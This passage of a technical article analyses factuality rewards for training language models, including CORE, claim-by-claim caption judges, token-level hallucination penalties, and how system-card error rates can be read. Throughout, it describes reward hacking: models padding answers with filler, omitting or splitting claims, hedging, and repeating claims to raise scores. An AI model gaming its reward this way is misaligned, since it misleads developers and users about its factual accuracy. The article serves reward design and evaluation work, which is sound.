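With CORE, normal text scored highest in every column, and its biography and geography scores hardly changed. Biographies with deliberately inserted errors never overtook the clean ones under CORE, whereas without it they had done so after fewer than ten padding sentences. The choice of entailment model made almost no difference to the scores. However, normal medical answers lost 12 points, and Mistral's trivial geography texts still scored 53.7 percent.

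CORE's final score is still a fraction, so leaving out doubtful claims can still raise it. A designer could convert it into a per-claim score by giving one point for each selected claim that is correct and nothing for the rest. The penalty should still apply to every wrong claim, selected or not. Otherwise, the model could make minor false statements without penalty.

Nobody trained a model against CORE in these experiments, and a trained model might learn to produce filler that the list doesn't cover. When Chen and colleagues' model had little information about Leon Wildes, it wrote about immigration law. A fact about visa rules doesn't follow from "Leon Wildes is a person", so it could get a high weight, and only the relevance check would filter it out.

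### Is a surprising claim worth more?

CORE uses surprise to select claims and then counts each selected claim once. Using the surprise weight as the claim's value v would reward unusual facts more than ordinary ones, but it would also lower the confidence threshold for the claims that a model is most likely to invent. With a penalty of c = 2, a claim with v = 4.6 is worth making if it has at least a 30 percent chance of being right, compared with 67 percent when v is 1. Multiplying the penalty by v as well would keep the threshold at 67 percent.

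*LongR* (2026) reports a related problem in training models to reason over long documents. One version of its reward measured how much the document reduced the model's uncertainty about each passage the model wrote. This reduction has no upper limit and is largest for text that is hard to predict in the first place. The model learned to write needlessly wordy or esoteric passages. A relative version of the reward, which adjusts for how hard the text is to predict, gave better results.

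### Penalties on the whole answer

Many designers keep the factuality term unchanged and add a separate penalty for uninformative text. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* penalizes low "information density", which mainly targets omission rather than padding. A judge model gives an answer 1.0 if it is merely sufficient, 0.5 if it adds some relevant information and 0 if it is rich and comprehensive. The reward subtracts 0.2 times this number. It also subtracts 0.2 for formatting faults, including meaningless repetition.

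These penalties are small next to the main term, which is 1 if every claim is supported and 0 otherwise. Suppose each claim independently has a 90 percent chance of being right. A bare answer with five claims is entirely correct 59 percent of the time and scores 0.39 on average after the density penalty. A rich answer with eight claims averages 0.43, but one with nine scores slightly less than the bare answer. So the penalty offsets the risk of only about three extra claims. In practice, answers to LongFact prompts fell from about 23 claims before training to between 11 and 16 afterward.

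The researchers also tried two replacements for the density penalty. One gave a bonus when a judge found the answer more informative than the original model's answer. This didn't increase the number of claims, perhaps because the original answers contained so many errors that the judge kept preferring the shorter ones. The other rewarded the ratio of claims in the new answer to claims in the original, capped at 1. Answers got longer, but this version had the lowest accuracy on all three long-answer tests.

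Penalties for repetition also need care. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) compares two designs for small reasoning models. The simpler one penalizes each sentence once for every similar sentence before it, so ten near-identical sentences would incur 45 penalties, although only nine of them are repeats. The paper found that these penalties accumulate in long outputs and can make the reward fluctuate widely during training, so its preferred design penalizes only sentences that the model actually repeats.

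A relevance check can also apply to the whole answer or to each claim. Chen and colleagues give each answer one relevance verdict, and enough filler can outweigh it. Amatya and colleagues label each claim, and suggest that future rewards credit only claims that are both relevant and supported. Their labels might not be accurate enough for training, since their filter also removed many claims that may have belonged in the answer. In a per-claim score, a useful claim mislabeled as irrelevant would earn nothing if right and still lose c points if wrong, so the model would learn to omit such claims.

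### Comparing captions one difference at a time

Deciding whether a claim is useful is easier with something to compare it to. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) trains an image captioner by comparing each of its captions with a reference caption written by Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The reference mainly serves to draw the judge's attention to things worth checking, so it doesn't have to be complete or correct.

The judge, also Gemini 3 Pro, receives the image and both captions. It lists concrete differences between the captions, such as the color of an awning or the number of chairs, and checks each one against the image. Either caption can be right, or both, or neither. The judge then records the errors in each caption and rates their severity. Style errors are minor (with a default weight of 1), omitted or incomplete details are medium (1.25), and false statements are major (1.6).

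Let D be the number of differences, A the weighted errors in the captioner's text and B the weighted errors in the reference. The paper tests two rewards:

- Actor-only: 1 − A/(1.6 × D)
- Relative: ½ − ½ × (A − B)/(1.6 × D), with the fraction limited to between −1 and 1

Suppose the judge finds five differences. The captioner made one false statement and left out one detail, so A = 2.85, and the reference left out one detail, so B = 1.25. The actor-only reward is 1 − 2.85/8 = 0.64, and the relative reward is 0.40.

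Both rewards are fractions again, and the captioner has some control over the denominator. If it adds five correct details that the reference lacks, and the judge lists them as new differences, D rises to 10. The actor-only reward rises to 0.82, even though both errors remain. The relative reward rises to 0.45, or to 0.65 if the judge also counts each detail as an omission by the reference. This is often desirable, since readers of a long caption want correct new details. But the added details still dilute the errors, and an obvious detail can raise the reward as much as an informative one.

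The incentive to leave things out is weaker than with CHAIR, because a detail that appears only in the reference can count as an error for the captioner. This works only if the judge finds differences, and a very short or vague caption might give it nothing to compare, leaving D = 0. Such captions receive a neutral reward, because scoring them 1 for having no errors would encourage the captioner to write them.

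Vague wording is another way to avoid errors. The judge's instructions treat repetition as an error, as well as wording like "red or orange" when the image clearly shows red. A program then counts hedging phrases such as "possibly" and "appears". It allows one for every 90 words and multiplies the reward by about 0.9 for each extra one. A 200-word caption with seven such phrases has five too many, so it keeps 61 percent of its reward. Without this penalty, hedging phrases rose from 0.89 to 1.75 per hundred words, while hallucinations and missing facts hardly changed.

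### What the severity weights changed

The captioner was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model first trained to imitate Gemini's captions. The researchers then trained it with GRPO on 10,000 images and tested it on 160 images with captions written by people. They also trained two versions on a single "holistic" score from 0 to 10, and the judge saw the reference for only one of them.

Training with holistic scores quickly reduced hallucinations, but captions became much shorter and omitted more facts. Both effects were stronger when the judge had no reference. On Capability, a public benchmark that tests details such as colors and positions, the average F1 fell from 69.5 before this training to 67.9 with a reference and 65.8 without one. It rose to 71.5 with the relative reward and was nearly unchanged at 69.3 with the actor-only reward. A holistic score isn't a fraction, so a captioner can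 learn to avoid errors by saying less under other kinds of reward too. The holistic judge's instructions to penalize hallucination more than omission may have contributed, but the claim-by-claim judge's instructions rank errors in the same order.

For the relative reward, the researchers also varied the severity weights, before adding the hedging penalty:

| Weights (minor, medium, major) | Hallucinations per caption | Missing facts per caption |
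|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 2.18 | 0.49 |
| 1, 1.25, 1.6 | 1.60 | 0.76 |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1.32 | 0.92 |

Going from the first row to the last removes 0.86 hallucinations per caption and adds 0.43 missing facts. Anyone who considers a missing fact less than twice as bad as a hallucination would prefer the last row. The weights let the designer choose this tradeoff explicitly, which a holistic score doesn't allow.

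The weights give only rough control, however. A false statement is penalized 1.28 times as much as an omission in the second row and 1.33 times as much in the third, a tiny change given how much the results differ. On a larger set of 3,000 images, the strongest weights gave 0.86 more errors per caption than Gemini's captions, while the default gave 0.52 more. Some of the differences in the table may therefore be due to chance.

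Gemini wrote the reference captions, supplied the reward and judged the 160 test captions, so the captioner may partly have learned Gemini's preferences. Three human experts checked about 300 of Gemini's test labels and found 87 percent correct. Judgments from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 correlated moderately with Gemini's on which captions had more hallucinations (0.54) and less on missing facts (0.33). The gains on Capability are more reassuring because it is a separate benchmark.

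### Lowering the signal on the wrong words

Even if a reward scores each claim separately, GRPO normally applies the total to the whole answer, so a false sentence in a good answer is reinforced as much as the true sentences around it. *Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models* (Min, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) instead changes the signal for individual tokens.

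They trained a model called Perceval to compare an answer's statements with the image and return the exact phrases that are wrong. Each token in a wrong phrase receives A − α|A|, where A is now the answer's score relative to its group, and every other token receives A. The researchers set α to 0.1, so a token in a wrong phrase gets 0.9 if the answer's relative score is +1, and −1.1 if it is −1.

Adding true sentences doesn't reduce this penalty unless the training loss divides by length, which the objective printed in the paper doesn't do. But the penalty is mild, since a hallucinated phrase in a good answer still gets 90 percent of the encouragement that the correct phrases get. If every answer in the group has the same score, A is zero and the phrase gets no penalty.

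*BALTO* (2026) similarly argues that token-level updates tied to the whole answer's score inherit that score's noise. It proposes giving hallucinated tokens negative feedback and faithful factual tokens positive feedback, and balancing the two within each answer.

Min, Zhou and colleagues trained versions of Qwen2.5-VL to answer questions about images. They used Perceval only on the questions that depend on perception, and ordinary GRPO on the rest. These are results for the 3-billion-parameter model with different values of α. V* asks about small objects in large images, RealWorldQA uses everyday scenes, and MathVision contains competition problems with diagrams:

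| α | V* (%) | RealWorldQA (%) | MathVision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary GRPO) | 80.1 | 62.2 | 23.4 |
| 0.03 | 81.7 | 63.1 | 22.7 |
| 0.1 | 83.3 | 64.9 | 26.3 |
| 0.3 | 78.5 | 61.8 | 22.0 |

The best setting beats ordinary GRPO on all three tests, and the strongest penalty does worse than no penalty. The researchers attribute this to Perceval marking whole phrases, so that a strong penalty also discourages harmless words such as articles and prepositions. That is plausible, but the differences are small. V* has 191 questions, so the gain at α = 0.1 is six correct answers and the loss at α = 0.3 is three.

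During training, the share of answers in which Perceval found a hallucination fell and then leveled off. Min, Zhou and colleagues take this as evidence against reward hacking, since a model that was learning to evade Perceval should have kept lowering the share. This is weak evidence, because the share could also have leveled off once the model had learned to avoid the errors that Perceval catches most easily. The experiment also can't show whether token-level penalties make a model leave details out of descriptions, because the model has to answer each question to earn its main reward.

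### What do checking errors cost?

A per-claim score depends on a separate judgment for each claim, and those judgments are often debatable. Two of the researchers labeled the 300 claims in Amatya and colleagues' audit and agreed on 78 percent. VeriScore matched their shared verdict on 84 percent. Both researchers thought that 24 of the 300 weren't claims, yet each would add or subtract points in a summed score.

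The checker's errors matter most for obscure facts. Suppose a model is 90 percent sure of a detail from a local newspaper. With c = 2, the detail is worth 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 points to the reader on average. If the checker finds support for only 70 percent of such facts when they are true, the detail's chance of acceptance is 0.63, and its expected score is 0.63 − 0.74 = −0.11. The model would learn to leave it out. Giving inconclusive claims zero points instead of a penalty would fix this, but then the model could invent details too obscure for anyone to contradict without being penalized.

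### Who decides what counts as one claim?

Splitting a correct claim in two barely changes a fraction, but it doubles the points the claim earns in a sum. The four claims SAFE extracted from one statement about Longwood House would earn four points instead of one, or lose 4c if all four were wrong. Inconsistent extraction therefore also matters more with a sum. If one run finds ten correct claims in an answer and another finds twelve, precision is 1.0 both times, but the sum differs by two points.

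CURE is particularly vulnerable to this because the model writes its own list of claims. "She was born in Leeds in 1831" earns 0.4 points as one claim and 0.8 when split into two. Liu and Wang require each claim to be independently checkable, but both halves meet that requirement.

If a claim's value is measured by its surprise, splitting it into independent parts gains nothing. Suppose a birthplace has a probability of 0.1, a birth year has a probability of 0.2, and the two are independent. The combined claim then has a probability of 0.02 and a weight of 3.9, which is the sum of the separate weights, 2.3 and 1.6. The penalty would also have to scale with the weight, or splitting a wrong claim would still double the loss.

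### Setting the error penalty

The designer also has to choose c, and no single value suits every reader. Liu and Wang tested several values of ε, the amount they subtract for each claim. A correct claim earns 1 − ε and a wrong one loses ε, so c is ε/(1 − ε). The best combination of accuracy and recall came at ε = 0.6. At ε = 1, a correct claim earns nothing and a wrong one loses a point, so the reward only counts errors. As expected, the model became overly cautious and its recall fell.

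CURE also lets the user adjust how cautious the model is after training. Since the model states a confidence for each claim, a program can drop the claims below a chosen threshold before writing the final answer. A historian collecting leads might set the threshold at 0.2 and a pharmacist at 0.95, and both could use the same model. The remaining claims appear with their confidence next to them.

This works only as well as the confidence estimates. On FactBench, CURE gave a correct claim higher confidence than a wrong one about 67 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. A high confidence threshold would therefore remove many true claims along with the false ones.

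## How do the rewards compare on the same answers?

Suppose a question about the engineer has ten relevant facts, and a model gives five different answers to it:

- A gets eight facts right and makes two false claims.
- B is A with ten filler claims added.
- C gives two correct facts and stops.
- D is C with eighteen filler claims added.
- E gets nine facts right and makes one false claim.

Training should favor E, which covers the most facts and has only one error. The scores below assume that the checker makes no mistakes and accepts every filler claim as true:

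| Score | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision, S/T | 0.80 | 0.90 | 1 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Smoothed precision, S/(T + 1) | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| F1@10, counting any true claim | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.90 |
| F1, with recall against the ten facts | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.90 |
| Number of errors | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| All-or-nothing | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Per-claim score, c = 2, no credit for filler | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 7 |

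Only the last F1 and the per-claim score put E first.

Precision ranks C and D highest because neither contains an error. It also gives B and E the same score, although B has all of A's errors and E corrects one. Smoothing adds an imaginary wrong claim to each answer, which lowers C's score most because C is so short. It hardly changes D's score, so D ranks first and C last. B also passes E because, with the imaginary claim counted, three errors out of 21 is a lower rate than two out of 11.

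F1@10 gives D a perfect score for its twenty true claims, though only two of them are among the ten facts. When recall is measured against the ten facts, D scores no higher than C. B still scores 0.05 higher than A, because filler raises its precision. If the designer counted claims outside the ten facts as errors, B would fall to 0.53 and D to 0.13.

A reward that counts errors favors C and D for the same reason precision does. The all-or-nothing reward also gives both A and E zero, so correcting one of two errors doesn't raise the reward. The per-claim score doesn't count filler, so B scores the same as A, and D the same as C.

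These differences affect which answers training reinforces. If GRPO sampled the five answers as one group, their mean precision would be 0.92, so training would slightly discourage E, which scores 0.90. Smoothed precision would reinforce E by 0.01 and D by 0.15. F1 against the ten facts would reinforce E most, by 0.26, but would reinforce the padded B (0.20) more than A (0.16).

The per-claim ranking depends partly on the error penalty, c. At c = 3, A scores 8 − 6 = 2 and ties with C, the two-fact answer. At any higher penalty, C beats A. E stays ahead of C until c reaches 7. It is reasonable for C to catch up with E at that penalty if an error does seven times as much harm as a correct fact does good.

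The other choice is how many points to give filler. If each filler claim earns a full point and c is 2, D comes first with 20 points, followed by B with 14 and E with 7. D overtakes E even if the scorer mistakes only six of D's eighteen filler claims for useful facts.

### A test to run before training

A designer can make the same comparison with real answers before training starts. Amatya and colleagues scored the answers of finished models with several rewards, but edited answers can expose a bad incentive earlier. The test should use the same extractor, checker and reward code as the training run:

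1. Draw a few hundred answers from the model and score them twice without changing them. The difference between the two runs shows how noisy the scorer is.
2. Insert filler into each answer. Some should be true of almost anyone, and some should be true but about a neighboring subject, like the facts about immigration law in the answer about Leon Wildes.
3. Delete the claims in which the model has the least confidence. Deleting the claims that the checker rejected would be too generous, because the model won't know the checker's verdicts when it writes.
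4. Repeat a correct claim, both word for word and reworded.
5. Replace a false claim with the correct one. This is the improvement the reward is supposed to pay for, so it gives a standard for judging the other changes.

Applied to answer A, the edits change the scores as follows:

| Edit | Precision | Smoothed precision | F1@10 | F1, ten facts | Per-claim, c = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct one error | +0.10 | +0.09 | +0.10 | +0.10 | +3 |
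| Insert five fillers | +0.07 | +0.09 | +0.13 | +0.03 | 0 |
| Delete both false claims and two correct ones | +0.20 | +0.13 | −0.05 | −0.05 | +2 |

Adding five fillers raises F1@10 more than correcting an error does, and fillers are far easier to write. If the scorer counts every repeat, repeating a correct claim five times has the same effect on all four fractions as adding five fillers, and it raises the per-claim score by 5. If the scorer removes duplicates, the repeats change none of the scores.

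Inserting filler or repeating a claim should never raise the reward by more than the scorer's noise. Deleting claims is harder to judge, because sometimes the reader is better off without them. With c = 2, the deletion in the table removes two points' worth of correct facts and four points' worth of errors, so the reward should rise. The per-claim score does rise, but both versions of F1 fall. With c = 0.5, the same deletion would leave the reader one point worse off. The designer therefore has to choose c before running the test, even if the reward doesn't use it.

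The test can show that a shortcut raises the reward, but not that the model will find it, so it helps to look at the unedited samples too. If the higher-scoring answers to a prompt usually contain more filler or cover fewer facts, training will push the model in that direction from the first step.

### What should a trainer log?

The reward curve alone can't distinguish the five answers. At regular intervals, the trainer should score the model on a fixed set of held-out prompts and record the supported claims S, all claims T, wrong claims, coverage, length and refusals. Starting from A, the main patterns look like this:

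| Logged value | Padding (A to B) | Omission (A to C) | Both (A to D) | Real gain (A to E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported claims, S | 8 → 18 | 8 → 2 | 8 → 20 | 8 → 9 |
| All claims, T | 10 → 20 | 10 → 2 | 10 → 20 | 10 → 10 |
| Wrong claims | 2 → 2 | 2 → 0 | 2 → 0 | 2 → 1 |
| Facts covered, out of ten | 8 → 8 | 8 → 2 | 8 → 2 | 8 → 9 |
| Length | Longer | Shorter | Longer | About the same |

Padding and omission are easy to spot separately, but when they occur together, the first three rows look better than they do for a real gain, with many more supported claims and no errors. Only coverage shows the problem. Something like this may have happened with the Llama model that Chen and colleagues trained on precision alone, whose claim counts improved while its win rate fell.

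Measuring coverage requires a list of facts, but only for the held-out prompts. A hundred carefully made lists would be enough to detect a drop like the one from A to D. Without lists, a trainer can count distinct, relevant claims or have a judge compare the answers for usefulness, though both measure coverage less directly.

Refusals should be counted separately because a fraction can leave them out entirely. If refusals rise and coverage falls, the model is omitting whole answers. It also helps to separate claims that the evidence contradicts from claims that the checker couldn't settle. If only the number of unsettled claims falls, the model may just have stopped mentioning obscure facts.

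A model can also make more claims, so that correct claims, wrong claims and coverage all rise. OpenAI's o3 did something like this in 2025. Techzine reported that its hallucination rate was 33 percent, about twice that of the earlier o1, and that OpenAI said o3 made more claims overall, both correct and incorrect. Whether such a change is an improvement depends on c.

### Can readers of system cards rule out dilution?

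AI companies publish test results for new models in documents called system cards. A card can give the share of claims that are wrong, the share of responses that contain an error, or both. Adding filler can lower only the first figure, but saying less can lower both, as with the two forms of CHAIR.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives both figures for prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. A grading model with web access looked for errors, and humans who checked its claims independently agreed with it 75 percent of the time. The accompanying chart, OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, adds the number of correct claims per response. That makes it possible to estimate the number of wrong ones, in the last column below:

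| Model | Wrong claims (%) | Responses with a major error (%) | Correct claims per response | Wrong claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 12.7 | 22.0 | 7.7 | 1.12 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5 | 4.8 | 7.2 | 0.34 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9 | 20.6 | 6.8 | 1.01 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6 | 11.6 | 5.9 | 0.63 |

Dilution can't explain either improvement, because both new models made fewer claims than the models they replaced. Omission may explain part of the gain, especially for gpt-5-main, which made about 0.9 fewer correct claims and 0.4 fewer wrong ones per response than GPT-4o. If all the lost correct claims were useful, a reader would be better off with gpt-5-main only if c were above about 2.4. The same calculation for gpt-5-thinking and o3 gives a threshold of about 0.6, so most readers would prefer the newer model. The chart doesn't show which correct claims were useful, so the true thresholds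 could be lower.

The same card also describes tests of GPT-5 on LongFact and FActScore prompts, in which o3 lists the claims relevant to the prompt and checks them in batches of ten. OpenAI reports only the share of wrong claims, which for gpt-5-thinking is less than a fifth of o3's. Listing only relevant claims should remove filler about other subjects, but trivial facts about the right subject could still dilute the errors. The production results make such dilution unlikely to be the main reason for the lower share, though they come from different prompts.

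Later reports make it harder to check for dilution. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4*, the model's claims were 33 percent less likely to be false than GPT-5.2's, and its responses were 18 percent less likely to contain an error. These figures are possible whether or not GPT-5.4 made more claims. Suppose errors are independent and 80 percent of GPT-5.2's responses contained at least one. Making each claim a third less likely to be false would then lower the share of responses with an error by about 18 percent, with no change in the number of claims. If only 20 percent of GPT-5.2's responses contained an error, the same figures would imply about 20 percent more claims. Readers therefore need the underlying rates or the claim counts to know whether dilution played a part.

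OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5's claims were 23 percent more likely to be correct, but that its responses contained an error only 3 percent less often. It explains that the model tends to make more claims per response, but doesn't state in the text how many more. If the 23 percent means a lower error rate, and errors are independent, these figures imply that responses had roughly a fifth to a quarter more claims and only 3 to 7 percent fewer wrong ones. Most of the drop in the error rate per claim would then have come from the added claims rather than from fewer errors. The extra claims may well have been useful, but error rates don't measure usefulness.

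OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) drops the error rate per claim. Its two measures are the share of responses with any error and how often the model repeats an error that a user had reported. Padding can't improve either measure, but omission can improve both, since a model that avoids the subject of an old error won't repeat it. The card doesn't report claim counts, which would show whether Astra said less.

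The prompts for both the GPT-5.5 and Astra tests come from conversations in which users had flagged errors by earlier models. The blogger thezvi points out in *GPT 5.5* that this should give any new model a small edge. A test made from one model's failures includes questions that model happened to get wrong but leaves out those that only its successor would get wrong. OpenAI warns that error rates on these prompts are much higher than in ordinary use.

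Even a well-chosen measure is hard to interpret without knowing how many items were tested. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, reported that OpenAI's launch post first gave Astra's hallucination rate as 4.2 percent, then changed it to 2 percent, and then back to 4.2 percent. OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points between runs and that it had made fixes to give its best estimate. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Forlini that the system card didn't include the number of test items for the internal hallucination benchmark. With 500 independent items, a measured rate of 4.2 percent would be compatible with a true rate of roughly 3 to 6 percent. With 5,000, the range would be about 3.7 to 4.8 percent.

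Tests with short answers are much easier to check, because the number of questions is fixed. OpenAI reports that on SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22 percent of the questions correctly and 26 percent incorrectly, compared with 24 and 75 percent for o4-mini. Kalai and colleagues add that the models declined 52 and 1 percent of the questions, respectively. Per hundred questions, the newer model gave two fewer right answers and 49 fewer wrong ones. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 declined fewer questions than Mythos 5 and gave more right and more wrong answers, with a slightly lower net score.

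OpenAI already reports HealthBench scores in a way that exposes padding. The benchmark grades answers to medical questions against lists of criteria, and a longer answer has more chances to meet them. OpenAI notes that long answers can raise such scores artificially, so it publishes the original score, the average length and a length-adjusted score. On HealthBench, the adjustment subtracts 2.99 points for every 500 characters above 2,000 and adds points for shorter answers.

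Adjusting scores for length can reverse a ranking. In figures OpenAI published with GPT-5.5, GPT-5.1 had a higher original HealthBench score than GPT-5 (64.2 against 63.1). But GPT-5.1's answers were longer, averaging 4,222 characters against 2,904, and its adjusted score was lower (50.9 against 57.7). A length penalty can encourage omission, but OpenAI also publishes the original score and the length, so readers can undo the adjustment or choose a different one. Reports on factual errors could similarly give the numbers of correct and wrong claims per response next to the error rate, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.
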